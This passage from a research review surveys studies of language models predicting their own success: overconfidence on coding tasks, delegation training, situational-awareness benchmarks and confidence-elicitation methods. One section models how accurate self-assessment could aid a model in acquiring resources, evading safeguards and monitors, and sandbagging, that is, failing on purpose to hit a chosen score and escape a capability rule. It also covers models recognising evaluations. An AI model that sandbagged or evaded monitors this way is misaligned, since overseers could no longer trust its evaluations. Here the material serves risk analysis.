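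They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. At the cut-off p, a rational agent with winnings w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the utility, or subjective value, of a given amount of money. The scale is arbitrary, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and calculated the other values step by step. For example, if a model with no winnings accepts only when its confidence is above 80%, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar lowers its utility four times as much as gaining one raises it.

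All the models were risk averse at every level of winnings, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2. Each model's utility also rose with money, as a rational agent's should. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the problem lay in the models' stated estimates, and that their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates.

The evidence for this is thinner than two separate checks would suggest, because the check on utility could hardly fail. Rearranging the equation gives:

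u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

For any p between 0 and 1, the fraction is positive, so if one extra dollar adds utility, every extra dollar does. The conclusion therefore depends on how consistently models applied a cut-off. They could do this easily because the required reply put the percentage directly before the decision. A model that accepts almost everything will also fit a low cut-off almost perfectly.

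Risk aversion also has more than one possible explanation, because in this calculation it means only that the model's cut-off for accepting was above 50%. A risk-neutral model would have a cut-off above 50% too if it were correcting for percentages that ran too high.

### Estimates during a long task

In Experiment 3, Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported fault in an existing software project. They asked for a new estimate after every tool call and told the models that the accuracy of the estimates mattered, not success at the task. These tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning, so the researchers could leave hidden reasoning on for four of the models: o1, GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

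Contrary to expectation, the estimates mostly didn't get better as the models learned more about each task. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. In four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off), the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call.

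In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose during the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on tasks they would eventually fail. For example, a model's confidence after ten tool calls might be 90% on tasks it will solve and 70% on tasks it will fail, which makes them easy to tell apart. If both reach 95% after forty calls, confidence no longer distinguishes them. AUROC recovered in several Sonnet models when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work, so they seem to have had evidence of failure that they didn't use in their running estimates.

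Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC, and in some cases did worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes.

The late steps need careful reading because models finish at different times. If a model submitted its work after 20 calls, its last estimate counted for every later step up to 70. A late point on the curve therefore mixes estimates from models still working with old estimates from finished tasks.

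A model can also have a high AUROC across different tasks with little insight into how its attempt is going. Hathidara measured this for agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. In the first three estimates of an episode, one agent without special training had an AUROC of 0.83 across different tasks, but only 0.61 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Most of its apparent foresight came from knowing which tasks were hard. Barkan and colleagues used one run per task, so their figures can't separate this knowledge from insight into a particular attempt.

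### Limits of the experiments and results from newer models

Hidden reasoning was off in Experiments 1 and 2, so their results may understate how well a reasoning model could predict its success if it had time to think about the task without solving it. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating the contracts with long tasks, which would remove this problem.

They also had no human baseline, because paying programmers to do so many long tasks would cost too much. Without one, an AUROC of 0.65 might be poor, or it might be about what a programmer would manage from the task description alone. The closest comparison they offer is a study by Trent Cash and colleagues that used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. Models in that study separated their right and wrong answers about as well as people did, or better, and their AUROCs were similar to those on the coding tasks.

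All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer at the frontier, but work from 2026 finds the same overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, even though the agents had more information by then. The difference was not always significant, but it fits the decline that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models.

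Yang and colleagues gave 490 maths problems to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and asked which they would solve and which they would delegate. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right, and some chose to solve nearly all of them. These results extend the finding of overconfidence to newer models, but they don't show whether those models would become more cautious after a run of failed contracts.

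### Resources, safeguards and aiming for a chosen score

Barkan and colleagues think the results matter for risk because a system that accurately judged its own abilities would be more effective at some harmful things, even without being better at the underlying tasks. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* they modelled this for three situations: acquiring resources, getting around safeguards, and deliberately scoring low on a test.

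For resources, the researchers again used contracts, but applied the decision rule themselves instead of letting the model choose. When they used the models' stated confidence without adjustment, overconfidence led models to accept too many contracts, and GPT-4.1 accepted all of them. Llama 3 70B, the least capable model, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the rest. When the researchers corrected the threshold using past results, models did better than chance, but only on tasks of medium difficulty. Accepting every contract is already close to the best policy for a model that can solve nearly all the tasks, as is declining every contract for a model that can solve almost none.

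A single failure can expose a system that is trying to get around safeguards, just as it can expose the cyberattack agent described earlier. In the post's model of this situation, choosing tasks by stated confidence roughly doubled many systems' chance of success compared with choosing them at random. The estimates are very uncertain, and according to the post, ordinary programming tasks are a poor stand-in for evading a monitor.

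In the situation with a chosen score, an imagined rule applies to any model that scores above GPT-4.1. A more capable model could try to escape the rule by matching GPT-4.1's score. If it sees one question at a time, it can do this by failing on purpose just often enough to lower its expected score to the target. If it is overconfident, it will score below the target, as in the earlier example of a model aiming for 50 out of 100.

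In the simulation, Claude Opus 4 aimed for GPT-4.1's score and ended up well below GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, the worst performer on the benchmark. The other models also missed their targets by enough to raise suspicion. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* concludes that regulators should include questions that are too hard for the model. A model that can solve every question in a test is right to believe it can, and it can hit any target score accurately.

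These results are calculated from stated confidences, and no model was actually trying to score low. A model might correct for its overconfidence if it had seen its own past results or had read in its training data that language models are overconfident. A person helping the model might also correct for it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence limits several of these risks for now, and that calibration could improve quickly.

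### Rating one's skill at a whole task

Someone choosing a model for a project may want a single rating for the whole job. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings on 31 tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting from survey answers whether a person has diabetes. They gave four models a description of each dataset and prediction task, then asked each model to rate its own skill from 1 to 5, rate it from 0 to 1, and forecast the AUC it would achieve. AUC, the measure of ability used here, is the chance that, for example, a person with diabetes gets a higher predicted risk than a person without.

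GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its actual performance. For the smaller models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the relation was absent or almost absent. The spread of a model's predictions across people was a much better guide, explaining about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across datasets and 27% in Llama's. Spread matters because a model that gives everyone nearly the same risk can't separate the people who have diabetes from those who don't.

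Knowing a task's subject matter isn't enough to predict how well a model will perform. When Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, GPT-4o mini did very well on some columns and worse than chance on others. Only 19% of the variation in its performance was between datasets, so even a perfect rating of its skill at "medical survey data" would miss most of what determines whether a particular prediction will succeed.

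The models' risk estimates were better for identifying which individual predictions to trust. Predicted risks close to 0 or 1 were more often right than those in the middle, particularly on tasks the model did well. The AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was nearly 0.9 on the tasks where this worked best.

Asking models about their skill can still be useful, despite the poor results for whole-task ratings. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-assessment. Ratings related to competence predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence, and usually better. In larger models, all of these ratings were informative, while in smaller open models, ratings of ability and of the effort required were the most reliable.

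### Training a model to solve or delegate

Training may help when a model's estimates of its own success are weak. Yang and colleagues trained six models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. They had each model attempt every training problem five times, and labelled the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. They then compared two ways of teaching the model to predict the label.

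Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct output. In one version, that output was only the label. In two others, it was a short rationale followed by the label. The model wrote the rationale in one of these, and a much larger teacher model wrote it in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own analysis and decision 16 times for each problem. A decision that matches the label earns +1 and any other earns −1, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. This fails when all 16 decisions are the same, because no reward is then above average. The untrained Qwen3 models from Alibaba chose "solve" almost every time, so Yang and colleagues began with only the problems where the 16 decisions differed. Without this warm-up, the trained 8-billion-parameter model chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems.

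Plain accuracy would flatter such a model, because it can solve most of the problems. Yang and colleagues therefore use Macro F1. For each of the two choices, they calculate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision for "delegate" is the share of delegated problems that the model couldn't solve, and recall is the share of unsolvable problems that it delegated. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "delegate" and the F1 for "solve". A model that can solve 82% of the problems and always chooses "solve" has an F1 of 0.90 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", so its Macro F1 is 0.45.

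### When training changes the ability being judged

The same network solves the problems and judges whether it can, so training the judgement may damage the ability. Yang and colleagues measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | Maths: Macro F1 | Maths: ability kept | Science: Macro F1 | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
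| Supervised, bare label | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Supervised, own rationale | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Supervised, teacher's rationale | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

After training on bare labels, the six models kept an average of 34% of their original accuracy in maths and 20% in science, perhaps because they had learned to give a one-word decision whatever the prompt asked for. Reinforcement learning left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher.

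If a model loses ability during training, the original labels become wrong. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 100 problems before training. After training, it chooses "solve" for those 80 and delegates the other 20, but it can solve only 20 of the 80. Its choices all match the old labels, but only 40 (the 20 problems it can still solve and the 20 it delegates) are right given its current ability. For this reason, Yang and colleagues had every trained model attempt the test problems again and scored its choices against the new results.

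The old and new labels diverged as Qwen3-4B made three training passes over the science problems. With supervised training on bare labels, the model's Macro F1 kept rising against the old labels but fell against the new ones. Anyone using only the old labels would have concluded that the model's self-knowledge was improving. With reinforcement learning, both scores rose.

A model's overall accuracy can also stay the same while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels marking which problems the model could solve had changed. But measuring the same model twice would change about 5.4% of them by chance, so there was no sign that the set of solvable problems had shifted.

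Training a model to predict its own success can also change which tasks it can complete. Training a separate classifier on the model's hidden states avoids this because the model itself stays unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried this with two of the models, and the classifier reached a Macro F1 of about 0.70 in maths and 0.55 in science. Reinforcement learning reached about 0.85 and 0.67 in the same comparison. It also beat several forms of supervised training designed to protect the model's ability, so preserving ability doesn't explain its whole advantage.

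Part of the advantage comes from picking the right problems. The model described earlier, which chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems when it could solve 81.8%, was Qwen3-4B after supervised training with the teacher's rationales. Only 79.0% of its decisions were right. These figures imply that it could have solved more than half of the 17.6% of problems it delegated, and that it delegated only about 41% of the problems it couldn't solve. The version trained by reinforcement was right on 87.8% of its decisions.

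Reinforcement learning didn't always outperform supervised training. On science problems, the two tied for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning scored 0.57, compared with 0.61 for training on the model's own rationales. In maths, training the 8-billion-parameter model on bare labels gave a Macro F1 of 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 from reinforcement learning, but it reduced the model's ability by about a tenth.

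### Does the trained choice reflect the model's own ability?

The maths problems came from three sources: school word problems, a mixed competition set, and the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model could do well just by recognising the source. To check for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source. This lowered Macro F1 by between 3 and 10 percentage points, so the decisions did reflect some differences between individual problems. The trained models had scored between 0.75 and 0.89, while random choices at the right overall rate would score about 0.5. Well over half of the models' advantage over chance therefore remained after shuffling, and could be achieved just by recognising which sources were harder.

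Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choices reflected the model's own ability or the general difficulty of the problems. They gave 722 programming problems to models that they had trained only on maths or science, and used an unrelated model, OLMoE, to measure how hard each problem was. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the choices still correlated with the trained model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the trained model's success rate instead, the choices correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. A rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those on which OLMoE did worst, had a Macro F1 about 0.05 lower than the trained models.

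This is better evidence of model-specific knowledge than most earlier cross-prediction tests gave, because the trained model was given only the problem, while the rule used 32 of OLMoE's attempts at each problem. However, the test used only one comparison model, which came from a different family. A close relative of the trained model would be a stricter control.

Qwen3-4B's choices about which problems to delegate are useful even if much of their accuracy comes from judging how hard a problem is. On its own, Qwen3-4B got 69% of the maths problems right, and a model with 235 billion parameters got 86%. When Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems to the larger model, the two together got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number were delegated at random. Qwen3-4B probably still kept too many problems, because its training labels counted a problem as solvable if one attempt in five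 was correct, and here it had only one attempt.

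## What do self-knowledge tasks in situational-awareness tests measure?

Tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, often include questions about the model itself. Most of the questions have little to do with capability, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that the model knows what it can do.

Several of these tasks go back to the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues released in 2024. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a later test of whether models can recognise an evaluation, counts seven components in SAD. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) describe SAD as asking models to report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the setting in which they are running and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Together with newer tests, the tasks can be sorted like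 this:

| What the task tests | Example | Does it concern capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | Which company developed this model? | No |
| Actions possible for a language model | Can it use its good looks to persuade someone? | Yes, but only that of language models in general |
| Recognising one's own text | Which of two passages did it write? | No |
| Recognising the setting | Is this text part of an evaluation? | No |
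| Predicting one's own output | Which words would it associate with "beach"? | Only if the prediction is about success |
| Judging whether one can answer | Can it solve this chemistry problem? | Yes |

### Possible actions, own text and setting

*AwarenessBench* adapts four parts of SAD. Two of these form a set of 1,456 questions about what kind of thing the model is. One part tests whether the model answers personal questions as a human would, for example by saying that it needs three meals a day. The other tests whether the model understands what effects it can have on the world. One question asks whether writing thoughtful replies or relying on charm, wit and beauty is the more workable plan for persuading someone.

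The published averages imply that models got about 81% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that safety training helps, along with hidden instructions from developers telling models to acknowledge that they lack human experience. A model that has learned that language models have no bodies can answer many of the questions without knowing how well it does anything. The right answers are much the same for every language model, so they reveal little about any particular one. Where the answers differ, it is often because of how the model is set up. For example, one question is whether the current conversation can change how the model responds in future, and the answer could change if a developer adds a memory feature.

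In one test of whether a model recognises its own text, the model sees the first 128 characters of a passage and writes a continuation. This is paired with the original human continuation, and the two writers are labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one version, the model says which entity it is. In the other, it sees a second pair of texts and matches each text to an entity. A model can do the second version just by comparing styles, without knowing that either writer is itself. The first version requires the model to identify itself, but a model could do that without knowing how often its answers are right.

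In the last part taken from SAD, a model has to identify whether a text comes from training, evaluation or deployment (ordinary use). A model can recognise a test without knowing how well it will do on it. The later paper *EvalDetectBench* reports that nine leading models distinguished evaluation from deployment with AUROCs of up to 0.83, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

### The two capability scores in AwarenessBench

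*AwarenessBench* has 14,381 items in 15 tasks. It reports results for 18 models, none newer than August 2025, and for 36 people who took a smaller version. It sorts the tasks into four groups proposed in *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025): metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. In this scheme, situational awareness covers only the model's surroundings, and questions about the model itself mostly come under self-awareness.

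Only two of the 15 tasks compare a model's estimate of its success with its actual results. They are in different groups but use the same 453 expert-level questions. Of these, 198 come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam.

In the first task, which counts as metacognition, the model answers each question five times and states its confidence after each answer. The score is based on expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal-width bins:

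calibration score = 1 − ECE

In the second task, which counts as self-awareness, the model answers a question and then sees it again in a separate conversation. This time it says only whether it knows how to solve the problem. Because its earlier answer isn't in view, the judgement resembles in-advance confidence, reduced to "yes" or "no":

yes/no score = ("yes" and answered correctly + "no" and answered incorrectly) / all judgements

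In another metacognition task, models rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 18 statements from a questionnaire for people, including one about recognising and accepting one's limitations. The task has no results to compare these ratings with. The researchers treat higher ratings as evidence of better metacognition, which favours a model that overrates itself.

### How a constant answer can score 0.9

The calibration score has the weakness of ECE described earlier: a model gets a perfect score if it states its overall success rate for every question. The yes/no score has a similar problem. A model that always says "yes" gets a score equal to its accuracy, and one that always says "no" gets 1 minus its accuracy:

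| Accuracy on the questions | Score for always "yes" | Score for always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Neither model with a score of 0.9 distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. More generally, if a model has accuracy a and says "yes" to a random share y of the questions, its expected score is:

y × a + (1 − y) × (1 − a)

For example, a model that gets 30% right and says "yes" to a random 90% of the questions will score about 0.34. To interpret a published score, a reader therefore needs to know the model's accuracy and how often it says "yes". One remedy is to average the share of successes for which the model said "yes" and the share of failures for which it said "no". A model that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5.

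A model can also do well just by recognising where a question comes from, as with the maths problems that Yang and colleagues used. A model that gets 80% right on GPQA-Diamond and 10% right on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam will score 0.86 if it says "yes" to everything from the first set and "no" to everything from the second.

### Results for 18 models

The yes/no scores, as percentages, were:

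| Model | All 453 questions | The 15 questions also given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 56.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 56.3 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1 | 49.3 |
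| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23.6 | 29.3 |

*AwarenessBench* labels these figures as self-awareness scores, but they appear to come from the yes/no task alone. That was the only self-awareness task people took, and 16 of the 18 figures in the last column are multiples of 1/75, which is consistent with five judgements on each of 15 questions.

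Every model scored above 20.2, the reported score for random answers. But a model that chose between "yes" and "no" at random would score about 50, and 13 of the 18 models scored below that on the full set.

Very low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Claude 3 Haiku scored so low that reversing all its judgements would have given it 76.4. On questions this hard, most of its mistaken judgements were probably claims that it could solve problems it had got wrong, which would be overconfidence, as in the programming tasks of Barkan and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking has the highest score, but the score alone can't show whether it judged individual questions well or simply said "no" more often. On the 15 questions also given to people, it ranked near the middle.

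Across most tasks, the models' average score was between 22% and 46% of the way from the random baseline to a perfect score. If this holds for the calibration task, whose stated baseline is 25.2 out of 100, the average calibration score was roughly between 42 and 60. The average ECE would then be between 0.40 and 0.58, which is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on every task, so its ECE must have been below 0.5.

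### Comparison with people

The 36 participants were 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. They had up to five hours for 153 questions, of which 15 tested calibration and 15 tested yes/no judgements. They could use a calculator but not a search engine or AI tools.

The best model's total score was 66.8, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. The median model beat people only on the task of recognising the setting, so it did not beat them on either capability score. The lowest-scoring group of people was ahead of the median model by 18.1% in metacognition overall and by 50.6% in self-awareness.

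People's lead in self-awareness is weak evidence that they judge their own abilities better. Part of the lead comes from the task of recognising one's own text, where the researchers gave people a fixed score of 100% after three pilot participants made no mistakes. The yes/no task also favours people who find the questions far too hard. A student who guesses on every four-option question will get about a quarter right, and can score 75% by always saying "no". That student knows something true about their limits, but hasn't shown that they can tell which questions they will get right.

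If the researchers calculated ECE separately for each person in the calibration comparison, each score came from only 15 answers, and chance would have made even a well-calibrated person look worse. The median model also reportedly beat people on only one task, which is hard to reconcile with its published 26.9% lead over the best group of people on social awareness, a category made up of four other tasks.

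### Predicting one's own output

Ezra and colleagues tested whether models can predict properties of responses they haven't yet given. Suppose a user called Annie asks a model how it would reply to "Hi, my name is Eliza." The model should predict a greeting to Eliza. It could fail by asking Annie whether she wants to change her name, or by predicting a reply to Eliza that it wouldn't give. A language model can't run a copy of itself, so it has to estimate its own response.

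Ezra and colleagues gave 15 models three tests. In the first, a model lists five words that it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it sees a set of words and says which were probably in its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 63% of the words correctly. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, but most of the words weren't in the lists, so a model that always said "no" would also have scored above 50%. The models instead predicted far too many words. This test concerns a habit, so success at it would not show which tasks a model can do.

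The second test uses about 1,000 questions, some of which models are supposed to refuse. A model predicts whether it will answer a question, receives the question in another session, and in a third session judges whether its response was an answer. o4-mini again did best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched its later judgements only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse questions they then answered. Refusing mostly depends on what a model is willing to do, so this test has little to do with capability either. The scores also depend on how well the model judges its own response and on whether it follows the required format, since Ezra and colleagues counted unusable replies as wrong.

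The third test comes closest to measuring whether a model knows its own capabilities. The model ranks four exam questions from MMLU from easiest to hardest for itself, with the answers in view. Ezra and colleagues built 250 of these groups from ten subjects, then had the model answer each question separately to determine the actual order. Questions it answered correctly count as easier than those it got wrong, and when two have the same outcome, the one with the shorter response counts as easier. The score is the share of pairs that the model put in the right order.

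Suppose a model answers the first three questions correctly, using 100, 200 and 300 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and gets the fourth wrong. The actual order is 1, 2, 3, 4. If the model predicted 1, 4, 2, 3, it put four of the six pairs in the right order and scored 0.67.

Large models scored around 70% and small ones around 60%. GPT-4.1 got 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% and o4-mini 67%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% versus 80.1%).

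The scoring rule makes this task mostly a test of how well a model predicts response length. If a model gets 88% of questions right, a random pair contains one success and one failure only about 21% of the time. Response length determines the order of the other 79%. A model could rank most pairs correctly by knowing that formal logic questions take longer responses than geography questions, without knowing which questions it will get wrong. Ezra and colleagues also didn't have models make these rankings for other models, so the test can't separate self-knowledge from a general sense of difficulty.

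Over the three tests, o4-mini averaged about 73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%. Ezra and colleagues used prompts alone, while Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behavior well only after fine-tuning, so the low results don't contradict the Binder study.

### Memorised facts, general ability and mixed traits

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic criticism of these tests in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it and would generalise to other settings. Six of the studies, including SAD, concerned situational awareness. All three raters gave SAD the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on every criterion. The review concludes that,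 on balance, weak evidence suggests current models do not have situational awareness.

One objection is that models may have memorised the answers. A model might recognise an evaluation because it saw the questions in training, or describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned formula. This is a serious problem for questions about facts and possible actions, since many texts describe what language models are. It matters much less when a model judges whether it can answer a particular question, because its training data are unlikely to show which of the 453 questions in *AwarenessBench* it will get right. If it has memorised the answer to one of them, it will probably answer correctly, which would make "yes, I can answer this" an accurate judgement.

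Uuk and colleagues also point out that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, so SAD may partly measure general knowledge. Other tests seem less closely tied to general ability. Ezra and colleagues found no clear relation between their scores and ability on nine common benchmarks. Not every model had a result on every benchmark, so they couldn't simply average the results. They used the Rasch model, which gives each language model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty δ:

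expected score = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ability on this scale but scored only 50% on the self-prediction tests, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%. In *AwarenessBench*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking of chatbots, but their total awareness scores were 63.2 and 48.4 on the smaller set of questions chosen for the comparison with people.

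A test's correlation with ability doesn't show whether the test is valid. The correlation could be low because the scores are random, or high because more capable models also know themselves better. It is more useful to control for how hard the questions are for other models, as Yang and colleagues did with programming problems.

The third objection is that studies of situational awareness mix several traits, including calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and a real model of oneself. *AwarenessBench* gives this some support. Across its 18 models, correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from −0.70 to 0.91. In one self-awareness task, models are asked for each preference, such as a favourite ice cream flavour, ten times and rewarded for giving the same answer every time. Models with higher total scores tended to do worse on this task. If a model becomes less consistent in its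 preferences but better at judging what it can answer, its average self-awareness score may not change. The benchmark avoids this problem by reporting each task separately, but that doesn't fix the flaw in the yes/no score.

The review's overall verdict also depends on the raters' judgement. Uuk and colleagues would call situational awareness "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. It was the only one of the eight properties for which the direction of the verdict changed. Across all ratings, agreement between the raters was only fair by one common measure (Fleiss' κ = 0.24). That measure exaggerates the disagreement because most ratings were "caution", so raters would often have agreed by chance. A measure less affected by this gave 0.67.

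The review counts Binder and colleagues' study as evidence against situational awareness because the self-prediction it found generalised poorly. But the study's main result, that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, is evidence for situational awareness. Had the review counted the study that way, four of the six studies would have been favourable instead of three. The strongest negative evidence is a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed situational-awareness tasks in a restricted environment. It was the only one of the six that the raters found reasonable both in what it measured and in how fully it covered the property. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and none of the six studies mainly tests whether models can predict their own success.

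## How much does the way of asking change the result?

Researchers obtained the confidence figures in the earlier sections in several ways. Some asked models for a percentage, while others read token probabilities or compared repeated answers. These methods can give very different scores even for the same model, question and answer.

### Four methods and what they measure

Suppose a user asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*, and it answers "George Eliot". The simplest way to find out how confident it is is to ask for a number, and the model says 95%. Another way is to have it choose from a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Researchers have to turn the phrases into numbers to calculate ECE. If they count "Almost certain" as 1 instead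 of 0.95, the ECE can change by up to 0.05 even though the model's replies are the same.

Token probabilities need no extra question. For an answer of m tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives this formula:

token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the probability of one token given the text before it. Taking the m-th root keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If "George" has a probability of 0.44 and "Eliot" then has 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of 0.40 and a token confidence of 0.63.

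The last method is to ask the question repeatedly and measure agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Suppose ten samples give "George Eliot" four times, "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) three times, and "Jane Austen" three times. Agreement is 0.7 if the researcher counts the first two as the same answer and 0.4 if not.

So one question has produced confidences of 0.95, 0.63, 0.7 and 0.4. A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce one wording of the answer. Agreement between samples measures how stable the answer is, and it can be high for a wrong answer because a model that has learned something false may repeat it in every sample. A stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match what the network encodes about the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information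 about accuracy in models' hidden states, but it lay in a direction almost unrelated to the one for stated confidence (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction).

No method is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, versus 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But stated confidence had the lowest average error rate when a user keeps only the most confident answers (0.30, versus 0.44 for agreement). With 50 questions, chance could explain all of these differences.

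### The same answer in a different context

A token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, which makes 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and read the token confidence of that answer in different contexts:

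| Confidence | Mean token confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, after the bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Stated | – | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The two token readings had the same average ECE, but the models were mostly underconfident after the bare question and always overconfident after the original prompt. Stated confidence ranked answers better than the token reading after the bare question, but worse than the one after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context clearly reversed which method had the higher AUROC.

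Most of the change came from the prompt's instructions, even when they didn't mention confidence. Stated confidence beat token probability by 0.15 in AUROC, but an instruction to give only a short guess was enough to put it 0.02 behind. Earlier comparisons disagree about which method is better, and Kim and Kang note that those comparisons also differ in where they read the token probability.

With lettered options, researchers must also decide whether to use the raw probability of the chosen letter or rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that this choice changed ECE by 0.15 on average across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.89 with one method and 0.07 with the other.

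### Clustering on round numbers

Models that can choose any whole number from 0 to 100 use only a few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this in a paper that first appeared in March 2026 as *Rescaling confidence*. They gave six models 1,000 MMLU questions, the 1,319 maths word problems in GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The averages over the three sets were:

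| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Share of top three values | Accuracy at the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% |
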